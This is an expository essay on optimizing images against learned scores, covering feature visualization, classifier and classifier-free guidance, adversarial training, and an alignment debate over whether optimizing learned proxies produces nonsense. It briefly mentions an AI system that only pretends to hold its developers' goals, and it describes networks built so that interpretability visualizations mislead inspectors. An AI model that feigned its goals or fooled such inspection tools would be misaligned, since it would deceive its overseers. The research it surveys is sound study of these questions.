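Direct Ascent Synthesis combines layers, which change the search's path, with shifts and noise, which change the objective. Fort and Whitaker found that shifts and noise were not enough without the layers, so the path clearly matters. Their result is still compatible with the highest-scoring image being meaningless. Under the original CLIP objective, the optimized static that Salvatore and colleagues found scores higher than a real photograph, whatever coordinates a search uses. A longer search, or one with different coordinates, could still find that static.

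### What the network contributes

The layers and random shifts contain no information about any particular object, so if a new caption turns a castle into a canyon, the difference must come from CLIP. When the search uses a learned generator, it's harder to tell which network supplied the picture, because the generator also contains information about castles and canyons.

The regularizers can still supply much of what makes an image look natural, including smooth surfaces and a realistic balance of coarse and fine detail. They can also hide mistakes. Fel and colleagues warn that a realistic visualization may not explain a network, and that an image may need an unnatural spectrum to reveal a misleading cue the network relies on.

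In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (January 2026), Wybitul, Rando, Fort and a fourth co-author tested how often Direct Ascent Synthesis works by applying it to Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts images. They recorded Gemma's internal response to a word such as "Jupiter" at one of its layers, then searched for an image that produced a similar response at that layer. They repeated this for over 100 concepts and seven of the model's 34 layers. Then they asked GPT-5, which was not used in the search, to guess in one word what each image showed.

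When the question named the category, GPT-5 recognized more than half of the animals from Gemma's first layer, about 70% of the seasons, half of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. There are only four seasons, so random guessing would get a quarter right. GPT-5 almost never recognized famous people or nationalities. Without the category hint, it reliably recognized only animals.

Many of the images that GPT-5 recognized would be hard for people to identify. Some contained words describing the concept instead of a picture of it, which can raise the similarity. The search also gave extra weight to the middle of the frame to encourage a single central object, so the composition is partly the researchers' choice.

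Failed searches are harder to interpret. Wybitul and colleagues point out that the regularization may be too restrictive, so a failed search does not prove that the network lacks the concept. The results therefore give a lower limit on how often Gemma's responses to words and images correspond.

Wybitul and colleagues compared Gemma's responses to the words "apple" and "orange" with its responses to 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of random static. In roughly layers 15 to 22, both words were closer to the static than to any of the photographs, which helps to explain why the image searches collapsed at layers 15 and 20. In another model, InternVL 3, each word stayed closer to photographs of its own fruit in the middle layers, and image searches there still produced recognizable images.

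The pattern fits the calculation above, though it comes from only two models. Better coordinates cannot fix a score that is already higher for random static than for photographs. CLIP is a more favorable case, because it scores a photograph with a suitable caption slightly above random static. Static scores higher than the photograph only after a search has optimized it, and the layers make a search less likely to produce such static.

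### Visualizations unrelated to ordinary behavior

Even a clear picture of an object does not prove that the network uses what the picture shows. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualizations had nothing to do with how they classified photographs. They started with Inception-V1, a standard image classifier, and chose one unit that responds to feathers and another to donuts. They then trained a small detector to distinguish photographs from the images that appear during a visualization search, which it did with 99.49% accuracy.

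Geirhos and colleagues used the detector to switch a new output unit between copying the feather unit, when the input was a photograph, and copying the donut unit, when it was not. Searching for an image that maximized the new unit therefore produced a donut, although the unit responded to feathers in photographs. When they did the same for every unit in the final layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. With a small modification, they could make the visualizations show the Mona Lisa.

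They got a similar result without a detector. Visualization searches usually drive units to far higher activations than photographs do, so they added units that stay inactive until the activation is higher than any photograph produces. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then gave nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

These networks were built deliberately, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified Inception-V1. They visualized each class with Olah and colleagues' method and compared the activations caused by the visualizations with those caused by photographs. On their scale, 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Throughout the first two thirds of the network, the visualizations scored near 0, so photographs of cats were about as similar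 to a cat visualization as to photographs of pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Caution is also warranted because knowing a function's highest and lowest points helps very little in predicting its values in between. For x between 0 and 1, the functions x^100 and x^0.01 both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.5, however, x^100 is practically 0 and x^0.01 is 0.993. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no method that uses only the two extreme inputs and their values can guarantee better predictions than always guessing halfway between the minimum and maximum.

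This result limits what a visualization can show about a unit's everyday behavior, whether the image looks like a pepper or like static. The visualization of the modified feather unit is a poor guide to how the unit responds to photographs, but a good guide to what optimizing it would produce. The unit gives its highest values to pictures of donuts, so training a system to maximize it would favor producing them.

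*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) tries to make visualizations more faithful by matching feature responses to those of real photographs instead of maximizing a score. It records how strongly each feature responds across photographs of a class, then adjusts an image until its responses have a similar distribution. This discourages the repeated patches that a search for the highest score tends to produce, because photographs rarely contain so many strong responses at once.

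The ResNet50 used for the search recognized 99.9% of VITAL's images but only 29% of the MACO images and 21% of the Fourier ones, even though those two searches had tried to raise its class scores. Görgün and colleagues attribute the errors to irrelevant features in the images. The errors may also arise because raising one class's raw score does not stop another's from rising further, and because both searches scored altered copies of the image instead of the final one. Fel and colleagues had reported that other networks recognized MACO images much better, so the results seem to depend heavily on the classifier and settings.

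CLIP, which was not used to make these images, recognized 67% of VITAL's and 13% of MACO's, compared with 69% of real photographs. The 58 participants in a study also found VITAL's images easier to understand. But VITAL copies the feature statistics of real photographs from the target class. Those photographs provide information about the object's appearance that Direct Ascent Synthesis has to get from the network.

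## The view that a generative model keeps the search among realistic outputs

Blurs, layers and fixed magnitudes discourage static, but they still allow a search to produce almost any arrangement of shapes. A generative model restricts the search far more, because developers train it on real examples until its outputs resemble them. On this view, fooling images exist but matter little in practice, because a search that takes its candidates from a generative model will hardly ever reach one, however highly a classifier would score it.

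### Faces with noses

Soares's demand for a maximally facelike image was a reply to Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which responded to Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. Yudkowsky's example was an AI system whose goals leave out boredom, which might fill the future with repeats of one perfect moment. Grace pointed out that faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. Yet networks that learn faces from photographs don't leave out noses, and almost none of the portraits on a website of computer-generated people looked blatantly abnormal to her. She had once seen a face made of neon green goo, but guessed that developers could make such cases very rare if they cared to.

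Grace expected a network trained on many examples to make smaller errors than someone working from memory, such as a child who leaves the nose out of a drawing of a face or a person who leaves boredom out of a description of human values. Leaving out a whole component is disastrous, but that reveals little about the effect of smaller errors. She made an exception for a system that only pretends to have the goals its developers intended, whose real goals could be almost anything.

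Soares's objection was about searching for the highest score, so several of Grace's defenders in the online discussion looked at how developers actually use generators.

One of them, who posts as cfoster0, thought the "most facelike" image should be the generator's most probable output. The portraits came from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator learns to draw images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from photographs. The generator's input, called the latent, is a list of random numbers, each most likely to be near zero, so the most probable latent is all zeros. cfoster0 fed that latent to a face generator called StyleGAN2-ADA and got a normal face.

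The test is a little harder than it looks. If a latent contains 512 independent numbers with a standard deviation of 1, nearly every random latent has a length close to 22.6, whereas the all-zero latent has a length of 0. A generator with such latents would practically never encounter one near zero during training. But the test involves no learned score. Gao replied that somebody who wants a really good essay has no use for the most probable one, which would be a single word. (A language model multiplies the probabilities of successive words, so every extra word makes a text less probable.)

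Another commenter, Xodarap, asked why anyone would build a system that maximizes a discriminator's output. If a company trained a system to write plans for a paperclip factory the way developers train GANs to draw faces, the system's mistakes should resemble those of a face generator.

Jacob Cannell, who took the same side, described a design for such a planner. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps, and a diffusion planner generates a sequence of actions the same way. It samples plans that are probable given a goal rather than searching for the plan with the highest score. Cannell argued that extra computation makes the samples more realistic without turning the sampler into a maximizer.

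He therefore expected that an unrealistic plan, the counterpart of a grotesque face, would simply not work. The dangerous failure would be a realistic plan with the wrong result, like a lifelike picture of a corpse produced in response to a request for a happy child. He expected this to happen because the network that evaluates the outputs was too weak, so he proposed to keep retraining that network as the planner improves.

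Cannell also acknowledged that giving the judge more weight produces plans that score higher and look less realistic. Developers choose that weight, and it determines where the planner falls between sampling and maximizing.

### Searching over latents

The generator search that Nguyen and colleagues published in 2016 was an early test of the idea, though image generation has long since moved on to other methods. If G is the generator, z the latent and s the class score, the search maximizes:

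s(G(z)) − λ‖z‖

The second term is a small penalty on the length of the latent, with λ = 0.005. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score with respect to the latent is Jᵀ∇s(x), where J lists how fast each pixel changes with each number in the latent. If changing the latent numbers can't produce a pattern of static, that pattern adds nothing to this gradient.

A small step therefore changes the image by about ε · JJᵀ∇s(x). This is the same form as for the layers in Direct Ascent Synthesis, but the generator makes most changes impossible rather than just slower. A color image of 227 by 227 pixels has 154,587 values, and a latent of 4,096 numbers can move it in at most 4,096 independent directions at any step, fewer than 3% of the total. That is still about 200 times the roughly 20 dimensions that Salvatore and colleagues measured for photographs.

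The latents in this method are activations from one of the later layers of an ordinary photograph classifier, rather than random numbers, and the generator was trained to reconstruct photographs from them. Its training rewarded images that matched the original in pixels and features and that a discriminator could not distinguish from photographs. During the search, Nguyen and colleagues also kept each latent number between zero and three standard deviations of its usual activation. This limit substantially improved the images, so the generator was evidently less reliable on latents unlike those it was trained on.

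The results also depended on the layer, and with generators built for earlier layers, the search produced repeated fragments. Each number in an early layer affects only a small patch of the image, so the search has to adjust the patches separately, and nothing coordinates how many robins appear in the whole picture. Numbers in the later layer affect the whole frame, and the images from that layer's generator had a coherent overall structure.

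A coherent picture might still come entirely from the generator. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. They made the altered classes by cutting photographs into quarters and shuffling them for the first classifier, swapping the color channels for the second, and blurring the images for the third. They then ran the search with the original generator. For the ordinary classes, the search usually produced whole objects in natural colors. For the altered classes, it produced cut-up objects, false colors or washed-out detail, depending on the classifier.

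The classifier's information clearly affects the image. But the experiment also complicates the view that a generator keeps the search among realistic images, because this one was trained only on normal photographs and could still produce scrambled objects when they scored higher. It can produce images well outside the natural-image manifold.

The generator worked better for some classifiers than for others. It produced convincing scenes for a network trained to recognize places, which had the same architecture as the network that supplied the latents. The images were worse for GoogLeNet and ResNet, which have different architectures. The method also produced poor human and animal faces for units inside a network. Nguyen and colleagues chose the penalty, step size and number of steps that gave the best-looking images, and they found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its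 unit and how recognizable it was. Their results show that a moderate search through a generator can produce good pictures, but they don't show what the highest-scoring latent would produce.

### A separate term for realism

The 2016 search also tended to find the same picture repeatedly. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it produced a close-up of a plant against a green background from almost any starting point. The results resembled the few photographs that score highest for the class and lacked the variety of the rest.

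Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, tried to fix this by sampling images instead of climbing to a single peak. They wanted images that are both probable as images, with a high p(x), and likely to belong to class y, with a high p(y|x). Each step of their method is:

x_new = x + ε₁∇log p(x) + ε₂∇log p(y|x) + noise

The ε₁ term moves the image toward a generic photograph of any subject, and the ε₂ term moves it toward the chosen class. A third setting controls the size of the noise, which keeps the search moving among different images. When ε₁ and the noise are both zero, the formula becomes the bare pixel search that produces fooling images.

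Nobody can write down p(x) for photographs, but a network can estimate the gradient of log p(x). A denoising autoencoder learns to remove added noise from its input. If the noise is slight, the network's output minus its input, divided by the variance of the noise, approximates ∇log p(x), so the correction that removes noise also points toward more probable images.

Nguyen and colleagues first trained such a network on pixels, but it modeled photographs badly and the search hardly moved from one picture to another. They then applied the same formula to the latent of a generator. Adding a separate denoiser for latents sped up the search without visibly improving the images. They succeeded by reusing the networks they already had. They generated an image from the latent, fed the image back into the network that produces latents, and moved the old latent slightly toward the new one. This favors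 latents that change little when they are turned into an image and back.

The images became better and much more varied. According to the researchers, this learned preference among latents was the only difference from the older method. The generator alone excluded most static in both versions, but a preference among the remaining images still helped.

A large ε₁ made the preference too strong and pulled the samples toward generic images that no longer showed the class. The best version used an ε₁ of 0.00001 and an ε₂ of 1. These values don't show the relative influence of the two terms, because their gradients may differ greatly in size. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a captioning network, the method often produced reasonable images but sometimes produced unrecognizable ones with high caption scores.

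### Guiding a diffusion model with a classifier

Diffusion models made this division between realism and class much more effective. During training, the computer adds a known amount of random noise to a photograph and the network learns to predict that noise. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little of what it predicts at each step. If the noise in the current image has a standard deviation of σ, the prediction also supplies the gradient that the older method had to estimate with an autoencoder:

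∇log p(x) ≈ −(predicted noise) / σ

Here p(x) is the probability density of images with that much noise. Researchers in this field call the gradient of log p(x) "the score", which is easy to confuse with a classifier's class score.

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used a classifier to steer this process toward a class. Their method, classifier guidance, follows from Bayes' rule:

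p(x|y) = p(x) · p(y|x) / p(y)

After taking logs and then gradients with respect to the image, p(y) drops out because it doesn't depend on x:

∇log p(x|y) = ∇log p(x) + ∇log p(y|x)

So a model that knows nothing about classes can generate images of one class if a classifier's input gradient joins its own. Dhariwal and Nichol also multiplied the classifier's part by a guidance scale, s. Because s · log a equals log aˢ, the direction becomes:

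∇log p(x) + s · ∇log p(y|x) = ∇log [ p(x) · p(y|x)ˢ ]

The guided sampler is therefore meant to sample from a distribution proportional to p(x)p(y|x)ˢ. At s = 0 the class has no effect, and at s = 1 the sampler should produce images of the class in the same proportions as in the data. Larger values favor images that the classifier assigns to the class with more confidence. For values other than 0 and 1, the sampler only approximates this distribution, because adding noise to the reweighted distribution gives a different result from reweighting the noisy distribution.

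Each step draws the next image from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance Σ. Guidance moves the mean to μ + sΣ∇log p(y|x), where s is the guidance scale and ∇log p(y|x) is the classifier's gradient. Suppose the variance for one pixel is 0.01 and the gradient there is 2. A scale of 10 shifts the pixel's mean by 0.2. Near the end, when the variance has fallen to 0.0001, the same gradient shifts it by only 0.002. The classifier can therefore move the image most while the diffusion model's variance is still high, and the diffusion model corrects the result at the next step.

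Dhariwal and Nichol tried this by using a classifier to guide a model trained without class labels toward the class "Pembroke Welsh corgi". At a guidance scale of 1, the classifier gave the finished images around a 50% probability of being corgis, but they did not look like corgis. At a scale of 10, the probability rose to nearly 100% and the images were recognizable as corgis. Stronger guidance from the classifier improved the images here, whereas searching over pixels without a generative model produces static at high confidence.

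They measured the effect on images of 256 by 256 pixels. In the table, a lower Fréchet inception distance is better. Precision is the share of generated images that fall among the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall among the generated ones.

| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | Fréchet distance | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without class labels | None | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
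| Without class labels | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without class labels | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With class labels | None | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With class labels | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With class labels | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

A high scale makes images more realistic but less varied. For the model that already had class labels, a scale of 10 gave the most realistic individual images, but they varied so little that the set as a whole became less like real photographs. The model without labels failed at a scale of 1, although the derivation implies that this setting should be exactly right. Either the classifier's probabilities or the approximations in the sampler must have been inaccurate.

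Dhariwal and Nichol reported that they could raise the guidance scale tenfold without getting adversarial examples. This is some of the best evidence for the view, but the diffusion model may not be the only reason for the result. They trained their classifier on noisy images because it had to classify partly denoised ones, and this probably made its gradient less erratic than an ordinary classifier's. The quality of the gradient evidently still matters, since *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports better images when a robust classifier guides the diffusion model.

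### Guidance without a classifier

Classifier guidance adds the same kind of gradient that attackers use to fool classifiers, and the standard measures of image quality rely on an image classifier called Inception. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) therefore asked whether guidance improved scores on these measures simply because it was an adversarial attack. If so, the scores could improve without the images getting better.

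They removed the classifier to find out. Bayes' rule also works in the other direction, so a diffusion model that can generate images with and without a class label contains an implicit classifier:

∇log p(y|x) = ∇log p(x|y) − ∇log p(x)

With a guidance strength of w, the sampler uses this combination of the two noise predictions:

(1 + w) · (prediction with label) − w · (prediction without label)

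If the network predicts 0.30 for a pixel with the label and 0.20 without it, a strength of 3 gives 4 × 0.30 − 3 × 0.20 = 0.60. The sampler thus amplifies the difference the label makes. One network can make both predictions if some of its training examples have no label, and omitting the label 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well. Because the calculation starts from the prediction with the label, a strength of w corresponds to a scale of w + 1 on a model without labels.

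Ho and Salimans found much the same trade-off. The next table gives their results for 128 by 128 pixel images with 256 sampling steps. A higher Inception Score is better.

| Guidance strength w | Fréchet distance | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

So the measurements can improve without any gradient from a separate classifier. Ho and Salimans add that the combined prediction need not be the gradient of any classifier, since the network's design doesn't require it. This answers the suspicion that their own method is adversarial. It doesn't prove that the gains from classifier guidance reflected better images, but it makes an adversarial explanation of them less necessary.

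Guidance can still be too strong without a classifier. At a strength of 4, the Inception Score was the highest in the table, but the set of images was much further from real photographs than with no guidance. Strongly guided images also had unnaturally saturated colors. The difference between the two predictions still comes from a trained network, and Ho and Salimans note that a classifier derived from an imperfect generative model is not guaranteed to be accurate.

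Classifier-free guidance became the usual way to make diffusion models follow a written prompt, which takes the place of the class label. Some later models learn to imitate the guided result directly, which avoids computing two predictions at every step. Companies disclose little about their newest image generators, so it is unclear how many leading products in 2026 still use classifier-free guidance. Guidance by a separately trained classifier is now mostly of historical interest.

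### What a generator rules out and what it makes unlikely

A generative model can help keep a search realistic in two ways. It can limit the search to its range, the set of outputs it can produce, so the search cannot reach an image that no permitted latent yields, however high that image's learned score. It can also make some outputs far more probable than others, though a high enough score can outweigh that difference in likelihood. People who say that a generative prior keeps a search realistic often mean both effects without distinguishing them.

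The 2016 generator search relied almost entirely on the limited range of images its generator could produce. Nguyen and colleagues noted that the generator was not a true generative model because it assigned no probabilities to images. Only the simple limits on the latent favored some images over others. Diffusion models that work directly on pixels are nearly the opposite. They start from as many random numbers as the image has values and can in principle produce practically any image, including static, but static is extremely improbable.

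Including likelihood in a search can keep the results realistic even when guidance is strong. Suppose a single number describes each image, and two equally common classes have average values of −1 and 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. An exact classifier becomes more confident in the second class as the number rises, so a search that maximizes only this confidence increases the number without limit. When the search also includes the likelihood of the class, the most favored value is 1 without guidance, 1.68 at guidance strength w = 10, and 2.46 at w = 100. Even 2.46 is an ordinary value for the class, since about 7% of its members lie above it.

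That calculation assumes a perfect classifier. Suppose instead that 1% of a model's images are corgis, to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.9, and nearly all the rest are other photographs, to which it gives 0.01. One image in a billion is a meaningless pattern that the classifier labels "corgi" with a probability of 0.9999. Weighting each group by p(x)p(y|x)ˢ gives:

| Guidance scale s | Other photographs | Corgis | Meaningless pattern |
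|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% | 1 in a billion |
| 1 | 52% | 48% | 1 in 19 million |
| 10 | Almost none | Almost 100% | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 200 | Almost none | 0.7% | 99.3% |

The corgis and the pattern are equally common at a scale of about 153. Dhariwal and Nichol used scales like 10, far below that, which fits their good results. The classifier's output is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the pattern can gain only a little on the corgis with each increase in scale. A raw class score has no such limit. If the sampler weighted images by e raised to s times that score, and the pattern scored 20 points higher than the corgis, the pattern would already dominate at a scale of 1.

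If the pattern lay outside the generator's range, its share would be zero at every scale. This is the stronger protection, but it depends on what the range excludes. The scrambled objects from the 2016 experiments show that training on photographs alone does not confine a generator to photographs. Narrowing the range, for instance by setting tighter limits on the latent, would exclude more nonsense but also some good, unusual images.

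Neither range nor likelihood rules out the failure Cannell considered the real danger, a realistic output that is wrong. If a classifier counts water as evidence of a boat, as in the example with 1,000 coordinates, guidance toward "boat" can still favor a realistic picture of empty water.

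## The view that the classifier itself can be made safe to optimize

A generator is meant to keep the search away from the classifier's errors, but it doesn't correct them. Some researchers would rather train the classifier not to make those errors. They attribute the bell-pepper noise to ordinary training, which never penalizes a classifier for giving static a high score. They expect that if developers also trained the classifier on the images that fool it, a plain pixel search would produce a recognizable pepper without blurring or a generator.

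### The 2018 argument about squiggles

In 2018, Yudkowsky commented on a summary of the research agenda of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who was more optimistic about machine learning. One of the two critical disagreements he saw between them was about how closely a trained network can follow the boundary people have in mind when they label examples. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's weights, to leave "weird squiggles" in what the network learns, meaning special inputs that resemble the training data but get the wrong answer. He thought adversarial examples had exposed them in existing networks, and he did not believe any realistic amount of computing power would remove them. He also doubted that Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher on adversarial examples, would solve the problem before developers tried to build artificial general intelligence,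 though he would have recommended giving Goodfellow $1 billion to try.

Christiano guessed that classifying every small change to a photograph correctly takes more network capacity, and therefore more data, than classifying most of them correctly. He expected adversarial training to work with enough of both, and he asked whether Yudkowsky would predict the opposite. He added that a safe system need not copy the human boundary exactly. It could stay well clear of anything irreversible, and developers could keep training it on whatever strange inputs it produced. Christiano put the chance that alignment methods would keep working as AI systems grew at more than one in three, and he thought Yudkowsky was over 90% confident that they would not.

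Zack Davis's 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares the two predictions with published experiments and describes two findings that suggest different causes for adversarial examples. In the first, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier only on adversarial examples, such as photos of birds altered until a network classified them as bicycles, labeled with the network's wrong answers. The new classifier did well on ordinary photographs. The faint patterns that change the network's answer from "bird" to "bicycle" must therefore carry real information about bicycles, even though people can't see them.

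In the second finding, Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two spheres a point lies on. The spheres had the same center and radii of 1 and 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. The network's boundary was an ellipsoid, so it could have learned a perfect sphere. After a million training examples, it made no errors on 10 million new points, yet most of the ellipsoid's axes were too short or too long, so the boundary passed inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one along those axes. A random point lies partly along every axis, so these errors average out, but a search can find a misclassified point that lies mostly along a bad axis.

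That network had enough capacity to represent the right answer, but training it on another million random points would have improved it very little, because it already classified nearly all of them correctly. For Christiano's prediction to come true, training has to include a search for the remaining errors.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training adds such a search. Ordinary training chooses weights θ that minimize the average loss L, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst nearby image instead:

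min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a photograph, y is its label, δ is a change to the pixels and ε is the largest change allowed. Researchers usually measure the size of a change in one of two ways. The first is its length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with color values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The second is the largest change to any single value. For each photograph, the computer does the following:

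1. It changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
2. If the total change is now larger than ε, it moves the image back to the nearest permitted one.
3. It repeats these two steps several times.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the network is more likely to give the altered image the original label.

The first three steps are the same kind of pixel search that produces fooling images, with a limit on how far it can go.

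The example with 1,000 coordinates shows why adversarial training changes the gradient. The worst change of length ε lowers a linear score by ε times the gradient's length. With the original weights, the gradient's length is 3.35, so a change of length 0.30 can cancel the score of an object of size 1. This removes only 9% of the object, because most of the change is in the 998 unused coordinates. The weights on those coordinates raise the worst-case loss without improving accuracy, so adversarial training shrinks them. Without them, the gradient's length is 1.12, and canceling the same score takes a change of length 0.89. That change removes 80% of the object and shifts the background by 0.4, which people would notice.

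Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who gave adversarial training this form, tried it on handwritten digits. According to Davis, their classifier's accuracy collapsed only once an attacker could make changes of length about 4, and changes that large no longer looked like random noise. The search erased part of a 9's loop to make a 7 or a 4, and removed the middle-left part of an 8 to make a 3.

Davis points out that no program can check whether an image is an adversarial example, because the term depends on how the image looks to people. A program can find the change that raises the loss most, but a person has to judge whether the image still shows the same thing. He therefore describes a robust classifier as one whose answer changes only when a person's would.

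### Drawing with a robust classifier

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2018 that changing an image to mislead a robust classifier gives the image visible features of the wrong class. In 2019, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used this finding to build a set of image-generation tools in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. To generate an image of a class, they first fitted a simple distribution to photographs of that class, recording the average image and how the pixels vary together. They sampled a starting image from this distribution, then followed the input gradient toward the class, up to a fixed distance.

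The resulting images were varied and fairly realistic, and Santurkar and colleagues showed randomly chosen ones. Their network classified only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so a classifier can be useful for generating images without being very accurate. The same method filled in missing parts of photographs and turned rough sketches into images of animals. With a classifier trained only on horses and zebras, it could add stripes to a horse.

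They compared their images with those of BigGAN, one of the best image generators at the time:

| Images | Inception Score (higher is better) | Fréchet distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 331.9 | |
| Robust classifier | 259.0 | 36.0 |
| BigGAN | 233.1 | 7.4 |

The robust classifier beat BigGAN on Inception Score but did about five times worse on Fréchet distance. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often work on other networks too. Optimizing an image to raise one classifier's confidence can therefore raise the Inception Score, which depends on another classifier's confidence, without making the image more realistic, so the score of 259.0 is weak evidence of quality. Confident labels help much less with the Fréchet distance. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, the robust classifier's Inception Score was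 also lower than BigGAN's, 7.5 against 9.22.

The starting images also contribute to the results. The average image and the way its pixels vary together can supply a class's typical colors and broad layout before the search begins. This is a weak generative prior, with far less information than a trained generator.

Santurkar and colleagues also found that a robust network may still learn to rely on the background instead of the object if the training task is too easy. This happened with one of their horse and zebra classifiers, which was trained against changes limited separately for each pixel value.

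Randomized smoothing, the noise-averaging method that Kaur and colleagues tested, also gives a classifier recognizable gradients, as adversarial training does. No computer can average over every possible noise pattern, so the researchers estimated the gradient from 20 noisy copies of the image at each step. When the noise had a standard deviation (σ) of 0.25, the search tended to scatter features of the class around the image, while at σ = 1 it tended to produce a single object. More noise also makes the classifier more robust but less accurate. Unlike adversarial training, smoothing can come with a mathematical guarantee that the prediction stays the same within a certain distance of an image.

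Feature visualization uses the same averaging as a regularizer, so it is hard to say whether smoothing improves the search or the score. The main difference is that Kaur and colleagues also trained the underlying network on noisy photographs, so it could recognize objects despite the noise.

### Training the gradients directly

These experiments all begin with a robust classifier and find that its gradients are recognizable. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse. They trained classifiers to have recognizable gradients, without showing them any altered images, and then measured how robust they were. They minimized:

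classification loss + λ · sum over classes of (1 − cosine similarity between the input gradient and a target gradient)

Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so the second term does not directly reward short gradients, which other researchers had already linked to robustness.

Nobody knows the ideal gradient for a photograph, so Ganz and colleagues tried several substitutes. One points from the photograph toward the average image of the target class. A more principled one is the difference between a diffusion model's gradients with and without a class label, the same difference that classifier-free guidance amplifies.

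The table gives the accuracy of a small network on CIFAR-10 under a standard set of strong attacks. Two of the attacks limit the length of the change, and the other two limit the change to each color value.

| Training | No attack | Length 0.5 | Length 1 | 8/255 per value | 16/255 per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients matched to a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 30.43% | 23.97% | 1.92% |
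| Adversarial, length 0.5 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 18.81% | 19.63% | 0.50% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 per value | 82.49% | 56.57% | 25.26% | 37.59% | 8.02% |

Matching the gradients produced almost as much robustness to changes of length 0.5 as training against those changes. Even crude targets based on average images gave 47.25%, so the benefit does not depend entirely on the diffusion model. When Ganz and colleagues gave the gradient term more weight, the gradients became more recognizable and the classifier more robust. Because they changed the gradients deliberately, this is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation among existing networks would be.

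The gain in robustness lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 15 percentage points. For a vision transformer trained from scratch, matching gradients instead raised accuracy on unaltered images from 80.51% to 85.75%. The transformer also classified 61.02% of images correctly under changes of length 0.5, compared with 42.99% with adversarial training. Ganz and colleagues suggest that the extra term kept a very flexible network from overfitting a small data set.

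### Changes that also alter human judgments

If robust classifiers respond to the same features as people, an attack on the classifier should also affect people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this with nine categories, including dogs, birds, crabs and insects. They used an ordinary ResNet-50 and three versions trained adversarially against changes of length 1, 3 or 10. They used each network to alter photographs, with changes of length up to 30. Online participants then saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of the nine categories.

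A change of length 30 is small for these images. Spread evenly over an image's 150,528 color values, it changes each one by about 8% of its range. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130, and random changes of length 30 did not affect people's answers.

Changes designed with the ordinary network hardly affected people either. With the network trained at length 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When Gaziv and colleagues aimed for a particular new category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, up to the same length, did not raise that rate above its baseline. The effect was largely the same for viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds.

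More robust training was not always better. The network trained at length 1 matched people less well than the one trained at length 3, and with the one trained at length 10, changes had to be larger to disrupt people's answers. Even for the best-matching network, a change typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as much as the network's.

The forced choice among nine categories also makes the result look stronger than it is. A participant who answers "dog" may only mean that the picture looks more like a dog than a crab. When the search started from random noise, people chose the intended category 70% of the time, the highest rate of all, although the pictures for some categories were often unconvincing. The experiment shows that the changes carry information people can use, but not that people would mistake the results for photographs.

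Davis, who calls his own eyes inexpert, took these results as a clue that better methods, perhaps with more computation, could remove the squiggles. The results do count against a strong reading of Yudkowsky's prediction. On that reading, the searches should have produced squiggles that meant nothing to people, but they found changes that people recognized, at ten times the length used in training. The searches never went further than a length of 30 from their starting images, though, so they don't show what a robust classifier scores highest when a search can go anywhere.

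### Why the gradients become recognizable

Srinivas and colleagues explain recognizable gradients by comparing a classifier's sensitivity to two kinds of change. At a photograph x, they split a small random change u into a part along the natural-image manifold and a part perpendicular to it, u_off. For a score f, the relative off-manifold sensitivity is:

ρ₁ = average of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² / average of (f(x + u) − f(x))²

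The lower this ratio, the less of the classifier's response comes from changes that photographs don't contain. A second ratio measures how much of the input gradient points off the manifold:

ρ₂ = ‖∇f − ∇_on f‖² / ‖∇f‖²

Here ∇_on f is the part of the gradient along the manifold. If ρ₂ is zero, a tiny step along the gradient changes the photograph only in ways that real photographs vary.

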